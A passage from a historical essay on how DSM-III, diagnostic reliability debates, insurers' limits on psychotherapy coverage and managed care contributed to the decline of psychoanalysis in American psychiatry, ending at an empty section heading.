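From September 1977 to September 1979, psychiatrists around the country tested drafts of the manual in field trials that NIMH sponsored. About 500 of them used it to diagnose more than 12,000 patients. Some 300 worked in pairs so that the task force could compare their diagnoses. For adults, kappa was about 0.7 for the main classes of disorder and about 0.6 for personality disorders. For children it was lower, and in the second phase of the trials it fell to about 0.5.

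These figures were better than most in Spitzer and Fleiss's review, and the task force presented them as a success. But nobody in the trials used DSM-II, or any other system, on the same patients. The improvement might have come from the new criteria, but it might also have come from easier cases or from volunteers who liked the manual and took more care than usual. A fair test would have assigned half the pairs to DSM-II at random.

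Agreement also depended on whether the two psychiatrists shared an interview. In an early report, kappa was 0.78 when both attended the same interview and 0.66 when they interviewed the patient separately. Psychiatrists who hear the same answers have less to disagree about, but in ordinary practice a second doctor conducts a new interview.

### The fight over "neurosis"

The drafts left out neurosis, and this offended the analysts far more than the criteria did. They used the word for both a condition and the unconscious conflict they believed caused it. Spitzer and his colleagues said that nobody had established this cause, and that conflict could not distinguish the sick from the well if everyone had it, as the analysts taught. Klein added that the word was too loosely defined to settle, for instance, whether an eating disorder was a neurosis.

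The task force therefore split up the neuroses and distributed them among other categories. Phobic neurosis became five phobic disorders, by Kawa and Giordano's count, and the three kinds of hysterical neurosis became six disorders with new names. The task force placed depressive neurosis among the mood disorders, mostly as dysthymia, a long-lasting mild depression.

The analysts seem never to have defended "neurosis" by pointing out that European psychiatrists used the word without implying unconscious conflict, and that the ICD kept it. In *Neurotic illness*, a British defence of the term, Sims (1985) notes that it had been in English since 1784 and blames its troubles on the psychodynamic meaning Americans had given it. When Lane raised this argument with Spitzer, Spitzer conceded that it would have been difficult to answer, though he would have said that the category was too hard to define.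 But to win with this argument, the analysts would have had to give up the psychodynamic meaning, which was the part of the word that mattered to them.

Most of what historians know about the negotiations comes from a 1985 article by Spitzer and the political scientist Ronald Bayer. Spitzer had led one of the sides, so the article calls for some caution, though it does not present the process as dignified. By early 1979 psychiatrists in Washington were pressing to keep the term "neurosis", and there was a real danger that the APA would reject the whole manual. Spitzer's colleagues suspected that these opponents were worried about insurance payments. In April Spitzer proposed a compromise he called a "neurotic peace treaty". After more bargaining, the task force restored the old names in parentheses, as in "Dysthymic Disorder (or Depressive Neurosis)". The introduction explained that "neurotic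 disorder" described a condition without implying a cause.

The APA's assembly approved DSM-III and gave Spitzer a standing ovation. The analysts had managed to keep the word "neurosis" in parentheses after some diagnoses, but the manual left out their theory of what caused it. Later editions removed the word as well.

Mayes and Horwitz reprint a passage in which Spitzer describes the settlement in retrospect as "more appropriate to the encounter of political rivals" than to science. They cite page 195 of a 1987 work by Steven Sharfstein, but the passage probably comes from the article by Bayer and Spitzer, which includes that page number and whose subject it fits. Spitzer adds in the passage that each side believed important scientific truths were at stake. That may have been so, but neither side proposed a study that could have settled who was right, and the APA was unlikely to have waited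 for one.

### How the manual became compulsory

DSM-III appeared in 1980, with 265 diagnoses in 494 pages. Within six months the APA had received more orders for it than for all the earlier editions combined. No law required anyone to use it, but psychiatrists who ignored it soon ran into many difficulties.

The new manual was most obviously useful to researchers. A team in Iowa could now recruit patients with panic disorder and expect a team in New York to understand what kind of patients they were. NIMH supported the manual, and grant reviewers and journal editors expected researchers to use its terms. Medical schools and residency programmes based examinations on it, so young psychiatrists had to learn its criteria whatever their teachers thought of Freud. Insurers also asked for its diagnoses.

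The FDA approved a drug only if the company showed that it worked for a specific illness. With DSM-III, a company could recruit people who met the criteria for major depression, give half of them a placebo, and then advertise the drug for major depression. Many of the criteria were simple enough that the company could reproduce them for family doctors.

This does not mean that the companies wrote the manual. Spitzer told Lane that the idea was absurd and that no company had ever tried to influence a criterion. But he admitted that Upjohn, which was studying its drug Xanax as a treatment for panic, had paid for the site of one committee meeting, and that accepting this was a mistake. Batstra and Frances (2025) write in *Diagnosing the context is as important as diagnosing the individual* that organised psychiatry did not set out to design something for the industry, but that the companies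 were delighted with the result, as Spitzer later acknowledged.

Spitzer thought the manual was popular partly because it improved psychiatrists' opinion of themselves. "It may not be scientific but it looks scientific," he said. Other reasons, in his view, were that it appeared to solve the problem of reliability and gave official standing to conditions that clinicians already talked about, such as post-traumatic stress disorder and the analysts' borderline diagnosis.

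### How much reliability improved

Gerald Klerman declared in a debate on DSM-III that the problem of reliability had been solved. *The reliability of psychiatric and psychological diagnosis* (1983) stated that professionals could now reach high agreement on diagnoses, and that laypeople using a standardised interview could match it.

Kirk and Kutchins attacked this claim in their 1992 book, *The Selling of DSM*. They argued that the task force had called the old kappas poor and then praised new ones that were often not much higher. The clinicians in the field trials had worked with little supervision, and the published figures mostly measured agreement on broad classes. If one psychiatrist diagnosed panic disorder and his partner diagnosed a phobia, the pair counted as agreeing because both had chosen an anxiety disorder. Agreement on the exact diagnosis, which the new criteria were supposed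 to produce, must have been lower.

In the same year, a team that included Spitzer published a better study, in which clinicians used a structured interview to assess nearly 600 people twice. Agreement averaged a kappa of 0.61 for patients and 0.37 for people outside treatment. The average for schizophrenia under the old manuals had been 0.57.

Spitzer told Lane that there was some truth in Kirk and Kutchins's criticism, that Klerman's remark was regrettable, and that the improvement in reliability was "modest". He thought clinicians in a specialised clinic who used a structured interview could reach a reliability of about 0.8, but that the figure for ordinary outpatients was more like 0.6. He defended the approach by saying that nobody had a better one.

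The argument resumed before DSM-5 was published, when some of its planners proposed accepting lower kappas. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter of protest, noted that researchers studying children's skin lesions had called kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 poor, and expressed the hope that DSM-5 would do at least as well as DSM-III had. In the field trials, kappa for major depression was 0.28. Clinicians in these trials interviewed each patient on separate occasions, a harder test than most earlier ones. Still, Spitzer and Fleiss had found a kappa of 0.26 for neurotic depression in 1974 and had taken it as proof that the old manual was failing.

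So Kirk and Kutchins were largely right about the size of the improvement in everyday practice, but their case is weaker for research. A team that trains its interviewers and follows written criteria can achieve good agreement for many disorders, and other teams can at least see what rules it followed, which readers of a 1955 study could not do.

### Agreement and causes

None of this refuted psychoanalysis. Reliable diagnosis requires clinicians to agree on which patients have a condition, but not on why they have it. An analyst and a behaviour therapist can agree that a man who washes his hands for three hours a day meets the criteria for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and still disagree about what makes him do it.

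Spitzer told Lane that a psychoanalyst who traced panic to warded-off impulses could use DSM-III as well as anyone. *Descriptive and dynamic psychiatry*, a critique from the psychodynamic side, likewise argued that describing a disorder and explaining it depend on each other.

DSM-III did not support biological theories either. Spitzer objected when Klerman listed him among the neo-Kraepelinians, because the name seemed to imply a belief in biological causes and he claimed to be neutral. Batstra and Frances note that 45 years of brain research since then have not found a single cause in the brain for any disorder.

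Better agreement can, however, make a theory of causes easier to test. When researchers measure two things badly, the link between them looks weaker than it is, roughly by this rule:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If Freud was right about the causes of neurosis, analysts had as much to gain from reliable diagnosis as anyone, because unreliable diagnosis would make those causes harder to detect. Suppose a childhood conflict and a neurosis have a true correlation of 0.5, but clinicians judge each with a reliability of only 0.4. A study would then find a correlation of about 0.2, and might miss the relationship altogether.

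The old manuals had also protected psychoanalytic theory from disproof. DSM-I included repressed emotions in its definition of neurosis, so a psychiatrist who followed it could not diagnose a neurosis and then discover that the patient had repressed nothing. After DSM-III appeared in 1980, a sceptic could identify compulsive washers without accepting the theory, and analysts had to find evidence that repressed conflict caused the washing.

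## Insurers and cheaper therapists

Insurers welcomed DSM-III because for years they had been paying for treatment they had no good way to check. Before the war, most patients had paid their own fees. Mayes and Horwitz report that by the 1960s private insurance paid for about a quarter of outpatient treatment. Private coverage kept growing in the 1970s, and Medicaid also became a major payer.

### What a payer needs to know

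A man who pays his analyst $40 a session doesn't have to justify it to anyone. He may believe the sessions are curing him, or just like having someone to talk to, and he can stop when they are no longer worth $40 to him. If an insurer pays 80 per cent, each session costs him $8, so it makes sense for him to continue as long as it is worth $8 to him. The other subscribers pay the remaining $32 and can't see what they get for it.

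An insurer has to ask questions about treatment on its subscribers' behalf. It has to know what illness a patient has, because the subscribers agreed to insure one another against illness, not ordinary problems such as a dull marriage. It needs some idea of how long treatment will last to set a premium. It also has reason to ask about results, since a cheaper treatment might work as well.

The best record of how insurers saw the problem is the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Utilization of Mental Health Benefits Under the Federal Employees' Program* (1974), the transcript of two hearings. Thomas Tinsley, who ran the programme, said that an appendix can be removed only once, and that laboratory tests can show whether the operation was needed. He knew of nothing similar for mental illness. Robert Laur, a vice-president of Blue Cross, said that insurers needed clear definitions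 of the services they covered, along with records showing what each patient had received and sometimes why it was appropriate.

Analysts had a respectable reason for supplying little of this information. A patient who is supposed to say whatever comes to mind will probably say less if an insurance clerk may read about it. Laur agreed that doctors had to protect confidentiality, but he still needed the records.

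### The federal employees' plan

The government began insuring its employees in 1960, and by 1974 the programme covered more than eight million people, including dependents. Advisers had warned officials not to cover mental illness at all. The two nationwide plans, one run by Aetna and the other by Blue Cross and its partner Blue Shield, covered it with strict limits. Blue Cross, for example, paid for 30 days in hospital a year under its better option, and half of outpatient costs after a deductible.

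President Kennedy had asked for equal treatment of mental and physical illness, according to *Evaluation of Parity in the Federal Employees Health Benefits (FEHB) Program* (2004), a study for the Department of Health and Human Services. Both plans provided equal coverage from 1967. Under Blue Cross's better option, a patient in outpatient therapy paid the first $100 each year and a fifth of the rest, with no special limit on visits.

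Insurers' spending on mental illness then rose quickly. It made up 5.4 per cent of Blue Cross's payments in 1967 and 7.3 per cent in 1973. At Aetna the share rose from 7 per cent in 1969 to 12 per cent in 1973, all of it spent on about 1 per cent of its members. Medical care of every kind was becoming more expensive, but between 1969 and 1972 Blue Cross's payments per member rose by 69 per cent for mental conditions, compared with 48 per cent for all conditions.

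The Washington area had 17 per cent of Aetna's federal members but accounted for 48.5 per cent of their mental health expenses. Witnesses pointed out that Washington had many psychiatrists and many well-educated people, who use more therapy everywhere. Tinsley had also heard that therapists were overtreating patients because the insurance was so generous. About 60 per cent of Aetna's mental health payments in the area were for less complex diagnoses such as anxiety and depressive neuroses, compared with a little over half nationwide. These were among the diagnoses on which psychiatrists agreed least.

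The subcommittee's chairman, Jerome Waldie, wanted to know whether this was overuse. He complained that the insurers' statistics were too weak to settle the question, that the therapists denied there was a problem, and that he didn't "know how to find out". The insurers hoped that peer review, in which psychiatrists check one another's cases, would help. But Laur admitted that reviewers had no agreed standards to apply, and Washington already had one of the country's first peer review groups. A committee of psychiatrists who believed in long treatment would have had little reason to call four years excessive.

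Both insurers had proposed cuts for 1975. Blue Cross apparently withdrew its proposal after newspapers reported it, although Laur and Tinsley refused to confirm this. Aetna's witness assured the subcommittee that his company tried to treat mental conditions like any physical illness. *Utilization and cost of mental illness coverage* (1978) records that Aetna sharply reduced its mental health benefits in 1975. By the middle of the decade, Aetna covered at most 20 outpatient visits and 40 hospital days a year. Its mental patients had been averaging 37 office visits and 43 hospital days.

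### What twenty visits covered

Patients in psychoanalysis generally came four times a week for 48 weeks a year. Over four years that makes:

sessions in the analysis = 4 × 48 × 4 = 768

sessions within the limit = 20 × 4 = 80

At $40 a session, a year of analysis cost $7,680, of which the patient paid $1,616 on Blue Cross's terms. Under a plan that applied the same terms to only 20 visits, about a tenth of the treatment, he would pay $7,120, more than four times as much. The limit would not affect someone who saw a psychiatrist a dozen times a year.

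### The psychiatrists' defence

The APA sent Louis Reed, a health economist, to argue that the benefits were under control. He had figures for 29,541 people who claimed doctors' charges for mental conditions under Blue Cross's better option in 1973, nearly all for outpatient care. The table shows his distribution, with visits estimated at $30 each.

| Charges in the year | Approximate visits | Patients | Share of all charges |
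|---|---|---|---|
| Under $500 | Up to 16 | 62% | 15% |
| $500 to $2,000 | 16 to 67 | 28% | 38% |
| $2,000 to $5,000 | 67 to 160 | 7% | 30% |
| Over $5,000 | More than 160 | 2% | 17% |

Reed thought that the 2 per cent with the highest charges, about 590 in all, were probably in psychoanalysis. In a separate survey, psychiatrists described the last ten patients they had seen, and about one in eight of those patients was in analysis. That method overcounts analytic patients, because someone who comes four times a week is much more likely to be among the last ten than someone who comes once a month.

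Psychoanalysis was also a small expense for the plans. It made up 5.4 per cent of Aetna's mental health expenses outside Washington and 3 per cent in Washington, or roughly half a per cent of everything Aetna paid for. Reed's figures imply about the same for Blue Cross. These numbers may be too low, since an analyst could bill a long analytic treatment as individual therapy, but they give little reason to think that psychoanalysis threatened the insurers' finances.

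An insurer could instead read the same table as a case for limiting claims. If Blue Cross had adopted Aetna's limit, the 62 per cent of patients with the smallest bills would have lost nothing. The others could have claimed at most $600 each, and the plan's covered charges would have fallen by more than half. Blue Cross would not have needed to judge whether anyone's treatment was working.

John Spiegel, the APA's president, estimated that 50 to 70 per cent of people who took physical complaints to a family doctor were suffering partly from emotional illness, so paying for therapy would save money on needless medical care. That may be true of some patients, but saving a few hundred dollars on tests would not pay for an analysis. Oscar Legault, speaking for Washington's psychiatrists, pointed out that surveys had found mental disturbance in about 30 per cent of people, while only 1 per cent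 of members claimed benefits. This is a good answer to the charge that too many people were in treatment, but it doesn't show that patients needed 190 sessions a year.

Reed also said there was no correct percentage to spend on mental illness. He said payments for polio had almost disappeared after the vaccine, and payments for kidney disease had probably risen because of dialysis.

Insurers feared that the cost of therapy would keep rising indefinitely, but later figures supported the psychiatrists. *Federal Employees' experience as a guide* found that use of psychiatric services within each state changed little between 1976 and 1979, after adjusting for inflation. Aetna had limited its mental health coverage by then, but Blue Cross still covered mental illness like any other illness. The growth of the early 1970s may therefore have been a one-time adjustment, as people got used to the new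 benefit and psychiatrists moved to where the insured patients were.

Blue Cross still reduced its coverage. *Reductions in coverage for mental and nervous illness* reports that the largest federal plan cut mental health benefits more than other benefits in 1981 and 1982, after nearly fifteen years of equal treatment. Competition between the plans may partly explain the cuts. Federal employees could choose a new plan each year, and a person who expected to spend $7,000 on analysis would naturally choose one that paid for it. After Aetna limited its coverage, Blue Cross was likely to attract more of these people, and it could discourage them by cutting its own benefits.

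### Asking for a diagnosis and for proof

While Spitzer's task force was drafting DSM-III, representatives of Blue Cross and Aetna "virtually begged" it for standard criteria, according to Mayes and Horwitz. The insurers wanted to separate mental illness from floundering marriages, trouble with children and difficulty in finding meaning in life. "Insurance is meant to pay for the sick, not the discontented," they argued. Analysts could not easily draw that line, because they taught that nearly everyone was neurotic to some degree. Several of the manual's designers later acknowledged that insurers' needs had strongly influenced its structure.

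DSM-III gave insurers less than they had asked for. They could now see a psychiatrist's diagnosis and check it against written criteria. But Mayes and Horwitz point out that the manual turned many of the problems dynamic psychiatrists already treated into separate disorders. A man who was miserable in his marriage might well meet the criteria for dysthymia. The manual also had no treatment guidelines, so an insurer couldn't use it to judge whether he needed ten sessions or seven hundred.

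Politicians asked for evidence more directly. In 1977 Senator Jacob Javits said that most of Congress agreed with him that mental health care lacked clear lines of accountability. In 1980 the Senate Finance Committee proposed that the government pay only for therapies the FDA had judged safe and effective based on controlled clinical studies.

This rule would have treated an analysis like a new drug and excluded psychoanalysis proper, since nobody had yet run a controlled trial of it. It would also have been hard to apply fairly. A drug company can pay for trials because it holds a patent and will profit if the FDA approves the drug, but nobody owns the right to sell psychoanalysis. Analysts would have had to find public money for studies lasting many years. The FDA never came to evaluate talking treatments, but the proposal shows how widely the standard used in drug trials had been accepted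 in Washington.

### Psychologists, social workers and shorter treatments

By 1980 the United States had about 28,000 psychiatrists, 50,000 psychologists and 300,000 social workers. The last two groups had together grown eightfold since 1950. Many social workers did no therapy. Psychologists now provided about a third of outpatient mental health treatment, as much as psychiatrists did, and social workers and family doctors provided the rest. Psychologists and social workers usually charged less than psychiatrists.

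Psychiatrists found it difficult to explain why their talk therapy was worth more than other therapists', since a medical degree did not obviously help anyone interpret a dream. Thomas Hackett, a professor of psychiatry at Harvard, wrote in 1977 that, apart from their medical training, psychiatrists offered nothing that psychologists, the clergy or lay therapists could not. Analysts were in an especially weak position because Freud had thought medical school was a poor preparation for their work.

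Some of the competitors also offered a much shorter treatment. A behaviour therapist might ask a man who is afraid of lifts to rank the situations he fears, from standing near a lift to riding alone to the top floor. He then works up the list, staying in each situation until his fear subsides, and neither of them has to find out what the lift means to him.

Aaron Beck, who had trained as an analyst, developed cognitive therapy. He thought that depressed people draw conclusions about themselves that the facts don't support. If a woman decided that nobody liked her because a friend hadn't returned her call, her therapist would ask her to write the thought down, list the evidence for and against it, and perhaps phone the friend to find out. Treatment for depression usually took up to about twenty sessions over a few months, and the therapist and patient could track her progress with a questionnaire.

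Cognitive therapy gave insurers much of what Laur had asked for, including a named condition, an expected length and a measure of the result. It also fit almost exactly within Aetna's yearly limit. At $40 a session, twenty sessions cost $800, while a four-year analysis cost $30,720. Researchers had mostly found that the therapies they compared worked about equally well, and an insurer choosing between equally effective therapies will pay for the cheaper one. Analysts could object that these comparisons hardly ever included a full analysis, but it was up to them to show that a full analysis achieved more.

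Psychologists also went to court after two Blue Shield plans in Virginia refused to pay clinical psychologists for therapy unless they billed through a physician. In *Virginia Academy of Clinical Psychologists v. Blue Shield of Virginia* (1980), a federal appeals court ruled that this requirement was anticompetitive and not needed for good medical practice. The requirement was hard to defend as a way to ensure quality because the plans accepted bills through any physician, and the court saw no reason to think that an average family doctor could supervise a licensed psychologist in psychotherapy. The court did not have to decide whether psychologists got results as good as psychiatrists did.

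A second lawsuit, over training, began in 1985, when four psychologists sued APsaA, claiming that its restrictions on non-physicians were a restraint of trade. The case ended in a settlement, and from late 1988 APsaA's institutes began to admit candidates without medical degrees. By the time psychologists gained entry, after fifty years, both big federal plans had already reduced what they would pay towards an analysis.

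Prescribing drugs was the one service psychiatrists still had that these competitors could not legally offer. A psychiatrist could also see several patients an hour for medication but only one for psychotherapy. Even psychiatrists who preferred psychotherapy now had a financial reason to leave it to others.

### Managed care

A limit of twenty visits is a crude way to control costs, because it allows a suicidal patient no more visits than a mildly unhappy one. From the 1980s, insurers increasingly used managed care, in which the insurer or a company it hires decides whether to cover each course of treatment. A therapist typically submits a treatment plan, and a reviewer checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and may approve only a few sessions at a time. Insurers also cover more of the bill, or cover it only, when the therapist belongs to their network and has accepted their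 fees and rules.

Insurance review was harder on analysts than on most therapists. An analyst could not say at the start which symptom he expected to remove or by when, and he would have to report to a stranger every few weeks. Many reviewers were bound to ask why a patient who was already working and sleeping well needed another three years of analysis.

In the federal programme, mental health and substance abuse fell from 7.8 per cent of all claims in 1980 to 1.9 per cent in 1997, according to the Department of Health and Human Services. The department notes that other costs, such as prescription drugs, grew quickly in the same years. If total claims had quadrupled, the dollars spent on mental health would have stayed about the same. The decline also includes hospital care and reflects fixed limits as well as managed care, so it is only a rough guide to what happened to psychotherapy. In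 1999, 98 per cent of the federal plans studied still restricted mental health or substance abuse care more tightly than general medical care in at least one way. Some of them allowed an average of 28 outpatient visits and 38 hospital days a year, close to Aetna's limits in the mid-1970s.

The federal programme restored equal coverage in 2001, and this time spending did not surge. The department's evaluators compared nine federal plans with similar plans outside the programme. Total spending on mental health and substance abuse treatment fell relative to the comparison plans in seven of the nine, but the fall was statistically significant in only four.

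The difference from 1967 probably came from how the benefits were managed. About two-thirds of the federal plans had hired specialist companies to run their mental health benefits, and the new rules covered "clinically proven treatment". No plan extended equal coverage to therapists outside its network. A patient whose plan officially allowed unlimited visits could therefore still have no chance of getting an analysis paid for. Spending on psychiatric medication rose substantially in all nine plans.

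### Cost or evidence?

Historians often cite a lack of evidence to explain why payers turned against analysts. Bar‐Haim (2026), in *The Traumatic Event in the Age of PTSD*, writes that insurers and the government refused to reimburse methods that nobody had proved effective, especially dynamic psychotherapy. This description fits the 1980 Senate proposal well, but it fits the federal employees' plan much less well.

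In 1974 the witnesses for Blue Cross and Aetna talked about rising costs, poor records and the lack of standards, but neither cited a study of whether psychotherapy worked. Aetna's limits also applied to hospital care for schizophrenia and to visits for medication, which good trials supported. Between 1977 and 1980 Smith and Glass published strong evidence that psychotherapy helps people, yet Blue Cross cut its benefits soon afterwards. If insurers had followed the evidence, they would have kept paying for treatments that had done well in trials and dropped the others.

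Insurers seem to have acted because of cost, but the lack of evidence helps explain why they could act against psychotherapy so easily. Dialysis patients, Reed's own example, also came several times a week, often for years and at great expense, and in 1972 Congress agreed to pay for nearly all of them. A patient whose kidneys had failed would clearly die without dialysis, whereas analysts had no trial showing what a patient would lose by stopping after twenty sessions.

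## How far psychoanalysis fell, and the competing explanations

By the mid-1980s insurers paid for only a small part of an analysis, and the official diagnostic manual no longer contained psychoanalytic theory. Psychoanalysis had lost the leadership of the profession, but psychotherapy declined much more slowly, and many psychiatrists went on practising it for another twenty years.

### Leaders, residents and recruits

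In the mid-1960s analysts or their sympathisers headed almost every psychiatry department. By the mid-1980s, according to Mayes and Horwitz, biomedical researchers had replaced clinicians as the most influential people in the field, and even critics of DSM-III admitted that the change was complete. Research money probably influenced whom universities hired. NIMH's research budget grew by 84 per cent in the 1980s, to $484 million a year, while President Reagan and Congress were cutting mental health services. The largest increases went to basic biology and to clinical research on schizophrenia, mood disorders and anxiety. A university that wanted these grants had good reason to choose a department head who could win them.

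Residents also spent much less time learning psychotherapy. Robert Wallerstein, who wrote the final account of the Menninger project, reported in 1991 that psychodynamic training had taken up 40 to 50 per cent of a resident's time in the 1940s and 1950s. By the early 1990s, psychotherapy training of every kind took about 200 hours, or 2.5 per cent of a resident's time. The early figure may be a rough impression, and Wallerstein was an analyst whose own field was shrinking. But even if the true figure was only 20 per cent, the share still fell by seven-eighths.

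Psychiatry was losing recruits before DSM-III appeared. Hackett, the Harvard professor who doubted that psychiatrists had anything unique to offer, wrote in 1977 that the number of medical students choosing psychiatry had dropped markedly across the country. Allan Hobson, who graduated from Harvard Medical School in 1959, recalled that 25 of the 125 students in his class went into psychiatry because they were captivated by psychoanalysis. In the 1990s he thought the number would be three or four. Hobson became a well-known opponent of Freud's theory of dreams, so he had no motive to exaggerate the old appeal of psychoanalysis.

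The size of APsaA is a poor measure of the position of psychoanalysis in psychiatry after 1988, when the association's institutes began to admit psychologists and other non-physicians. Total membership could stay the same even as psychiatrists left, because these new members could replace them.

### In the psychiatrist's office

The best figures on practice come from a federal survey of doctors' offices. In 2008 Ramin Mojtabai and Mark Olfson used it to show that the share of psychiatrists' visits that included psychotherapy fell from 44.4 per cent in 1996–97 to 28.9 per cent in 2004–05. Tadmon and Olfson (2021), in *Trends in Outpatient Psychotherapy Provision by U.S. Psychiatrists*, extended the series and found 21.6 per cent in 2015–16. They counted only visits longer than 30 minutes, but they included every kind of talk therapy, so the psychodynamic share must have been lower.

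Most of the change came from psychiatrists who gave up psychotherapy altogether.

| Share of psychiatrists who provided psychotherapy | 1996–2002 | 2003–2009 | 2010–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In no visits | 27% | 35% | 53% |
| In some visits | 58% | 54% | 35% |
| In all visits | 15% | 11% | 12% |

A small group of psychiatrists still practiced only psychotherapy, and its size hardly changed. Psychotherapy declined most steeply for personality disorders, from 68 to 17 per cent of visits, and fell from 65 to 30 per cent for dysthymia, which DSM-III had also called depressive neurosis. Analysts had considered patients with both conditions their own. The rate for schizophrenia stayed between 10 and 12 per cent.

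The survey doesn't record psychoanalysis separately, but it does record how often patients came. Since 2007, about 2 per cent of visits have been by patients who had made at least 99 visits in the previous year, and 82 per cent of those visits involved psychotherapy. So roughly 1.6 per cent of psychiatrists' visits were for therapy at about twice a week or more. In the early 1970s, when psychiatrists described the last ten patients they had seen, about one in eight was in analysis. Both figures overcount frequent patients in the same way, which makes them fairly comparable, and they suggest that intensive treatment fell to less than a seventh of its former share. The real fall in psychoanalysis was probably larger, since many patients who come twice a week are not in analysis. (The later figure does miss people in the first months of an analysis.)

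Payment had a lot to do with the decline in psychotherapy by psychiatrists. In 2010–16 psychiatrists provided psychotherapy in 45 per cent of visits when the patient paid, and in 15 per cent when Medicare did. Tadmon and Olfson cite estimates that insurers paid 41 per cent less per hour for psychotherapy than for medication visits. *Making Therapy Widely Available*, an editorial on their findings, also points to the lack of evidence that more expensive therapists get better results. Greater use of drugs explained much of the decline up to 2005, but psychotherapy kept declining in the 2010s, when prescribing rates were no longer rising.

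Psychotherapy has grown recently, but psychoanalysis has not revived with it. Psychiatric News (2025) reports that the proportion of mental health outpatients who received psychotherapy fell between 1998 and 2007. According to *Psychotherapy Trends in the United States* (2025), the proportion rose from about 32 to 38 per cent between 2018 and 2021, and inflation-adjusted national spending on psychotherapy rose from $30.8 billion to $51 billion. But the share of psychotherapy patients who saw a psychiatrist for it fell from 41 to 34 per cent, and the average patient had about 12 sessions a year, while a patient in full analysis has nearly 200.

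### What survived outside psychiatry

Psychologists and social workers took over most psychotherapy. Many of them still work psychodynamically, an approach with better evidence behind it than analysts had in 1970, but they can choose among a dozen others. Analysts could also work within the diagnostic manual by writing "obsessive-compulsive disorder" on an insurance claim and treating the patient exactly as before.

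One of the new diagnoses, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), even resembled a Freudian idea, because it allowed for a delay between a terrible event and the symptoms it caused. Bar‐Haim traces this to the psychoanalytic picture of a memory that is repressed for years and then erupts. He also describes how English departments became a centre of psychoanalytic thought in the 1980s. In 1984, for example, the literary scholar Shoshana Felman taught a graduate course at Yale called "Literature, Psychoanalysis and History", in which students read Freud and Dostoevsky and watched recorded testimonies of Holocaust survivors.

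Freud's ideas were easier to keep using in literary study than in clinical practice. A critic who finds rivalry with the father in a novel can show readers something they had missed, even if such rivalry has never made anybody ill. Literary scholars had no patients whose recovery might depend on the theory, and no insurers asking them for a prognosis.

### Four explanations and a timetable

Historians and participants have offered four main explanations of why psychiatrists abandoned psychoanalysis: science discredited it, powerful institutions needed standardized diagnoses, analysts' overconfidence provoked a revolt, or psychiatrists needed to protect their field from competing professions. The table lists the main events alongside the main evidence.

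| Years | Evidence | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–54 | Eysenck's comparison of recovery rates | DSM-I; FDA approves chlorpromazine |
| 1960–64 | Large drug trials by the VA and NIMH | Analysts and sympathisers lead the profession |
| 1966–68 | Heston's study of separated children; May's trial | DSM-II |
| 1971–72 | New York and London diagnoses compared | St. Louis group publishes its criteria |
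| 1973–75 | Spitzer and Fleiss on poor reliability | Vote on homosexuality; Spitzer takes over the manual; Aetna cuts benefits |
| 1977–80 | Smith and Glass find that psychotherapy helps | Pardes redirects NIMH; families form NAMI; DSM-III |
| 1984 | Gunderson's trial; Chestnut Lodge follow-up | |
| 1988–90 | | Institutes admit psychologists; Osheroff debate |

The leaders of the new psychiatry thought science had won. Klerman called DSM-III a "victory for science" in 1984. Melvin Sabshin, the APA's medical director, described it in 1990 as a triumph of "science over ideology". In 1997 the historian Edward Shorter wrote that Freud's ideas were vanishing "like the last snows of winter". Klerman and Sabshin had helped bring about the change they were judging, and in 1987 Klerman also called the manual "a political document in many ways".

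The dates fit this explanation poorly. Most of the evidence that chlorpromazine and similar drugs worked was available by 1964, and May's trial appeared in 1968, but analysts kept the leadership for several more years. Evidence plausibly takes time to affect a profession. A resident who read the NIMH trial at 28 would have been 44 in 1980, about the right age to run a department, and the decline in recruits suggests that young doctors were changing their minds before their elders did. But the trials concerned schizophrenia, which most analysts did not treat, and the best new evidence of the late 1970s was favourable to psychotherapy. Psychiatrists had good reasons from the research of this period to prescribe drugs for psychosis and to distrust the old diagnoses, but much less reason to stop offering talking therapy to unhappy people.

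Harrington denies that science caused the change at all. The drugs that biological psychiatrists praised in the 1980s dated from the 1950s, and so did much of the research on brain chemistry. In her account, psychiatrists with broadly Freudian views had promised to help cure poverty, crime and war, and in the 1970s critics attacked them. Opponents of the Vietnam War accused VA psychiatrists of hiding what combat had done to soldiers, and feminists accused analysts of covering up the sexual abuse of children. Biological psychiatrists then offered to make the profession medical again. Alan Stone, the APA's president, partly agreed with this view, blaming social activism for nearly destroying the profession.

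In *DSM-III and the transformation of American psychiatry*, Wilson gives a similar account of a crisis of legitimacy but puts more weight on psychiatrists' failure to say who was ill and who was well.

Harrington is right that no biological discovery of the late 1970s explains the timing, but other evidence damaged the analysts. Placebo trials showed that some treatments worked better than others, and reliability studies showed that psychiatrists could not agree on diagnoses, though neither revealed the cause of schizophrenia. Not all of the public hostility supported a turn to biology either. *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, which won five Oscars, is about a rebellious patient who undergoes a lobotomy. Anyone persuaded by that film would have distrusted hospital doctors and their physical treatments at least as much as analysts. The crisis therefore better explains why psychiatrists wanted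 a change than why they chose biology.

Mayes and Horwitz explain that choice most convincingly. They argue that no new knowledge led to DSM-III, and that it succeeded because a standard list of symptoms suited researchers, clinicians, insurers, drug companies and government officials. They reject the common view that the manual turned more of life into illness, because dynamic psychiatrists had already done that.

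However, people may adopt a manual for reasons its authors never had. Insurers helped to make this one compulsory, but they did not invent it. Spitzer said in a 2000 interview that insurance never came up in the task force's discussions and that insurers had been content with DSM-II. His account is hard to reconcile with the reports Mayes and Horwitz cite of insurers begging for clearer criteria, and with the admissions of others who worked on the manual. But the dates partly support him: the St. Louis group published its criteria in 1972, and Spitzer took charge of the revision in 1974, before Aetna reduced its benefits.

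Other scholars start from professional rivalry. Scull's *Contested Jurisdictions* tells the story largely as a struggle among psychiatrists, analysts and clinical psychologists over who was entitled to treat patients. In 1975 the United States had about 26,000 psychiatrists and 15,000 clinical psychologists. By 1990 there were 36,000 psychiatrists, more than 42,000 clinical psychologists and over 80,000 clinical social workers. These figures exclude psychologists and social workers who did other work, so they are lower than the totals usually given for 1980. Psychiatrists could not stop psychologists and social workers from offering psychotherapy more cheaply, but they could claim diagnosis and drugs for themselves. The American Psychological Association considered producing a rival diagnostic manual in the early 1980s, but only a third of clinical psychologists had heard of the project,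 and the association soon dropped it.

Competition from new therapists outside psychiatry explains why psychiatrists left psychotherapy better than it explains why psychoanalysis declined. The new therapists could have become Freudians, and some did. Clinical psychologists overtook psychiatrists in number only around 1985, when DSM-III was already in use, so competition probably did more to speed up the change than to start it.

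### Outside psychoanalysis or outside psychiatry?

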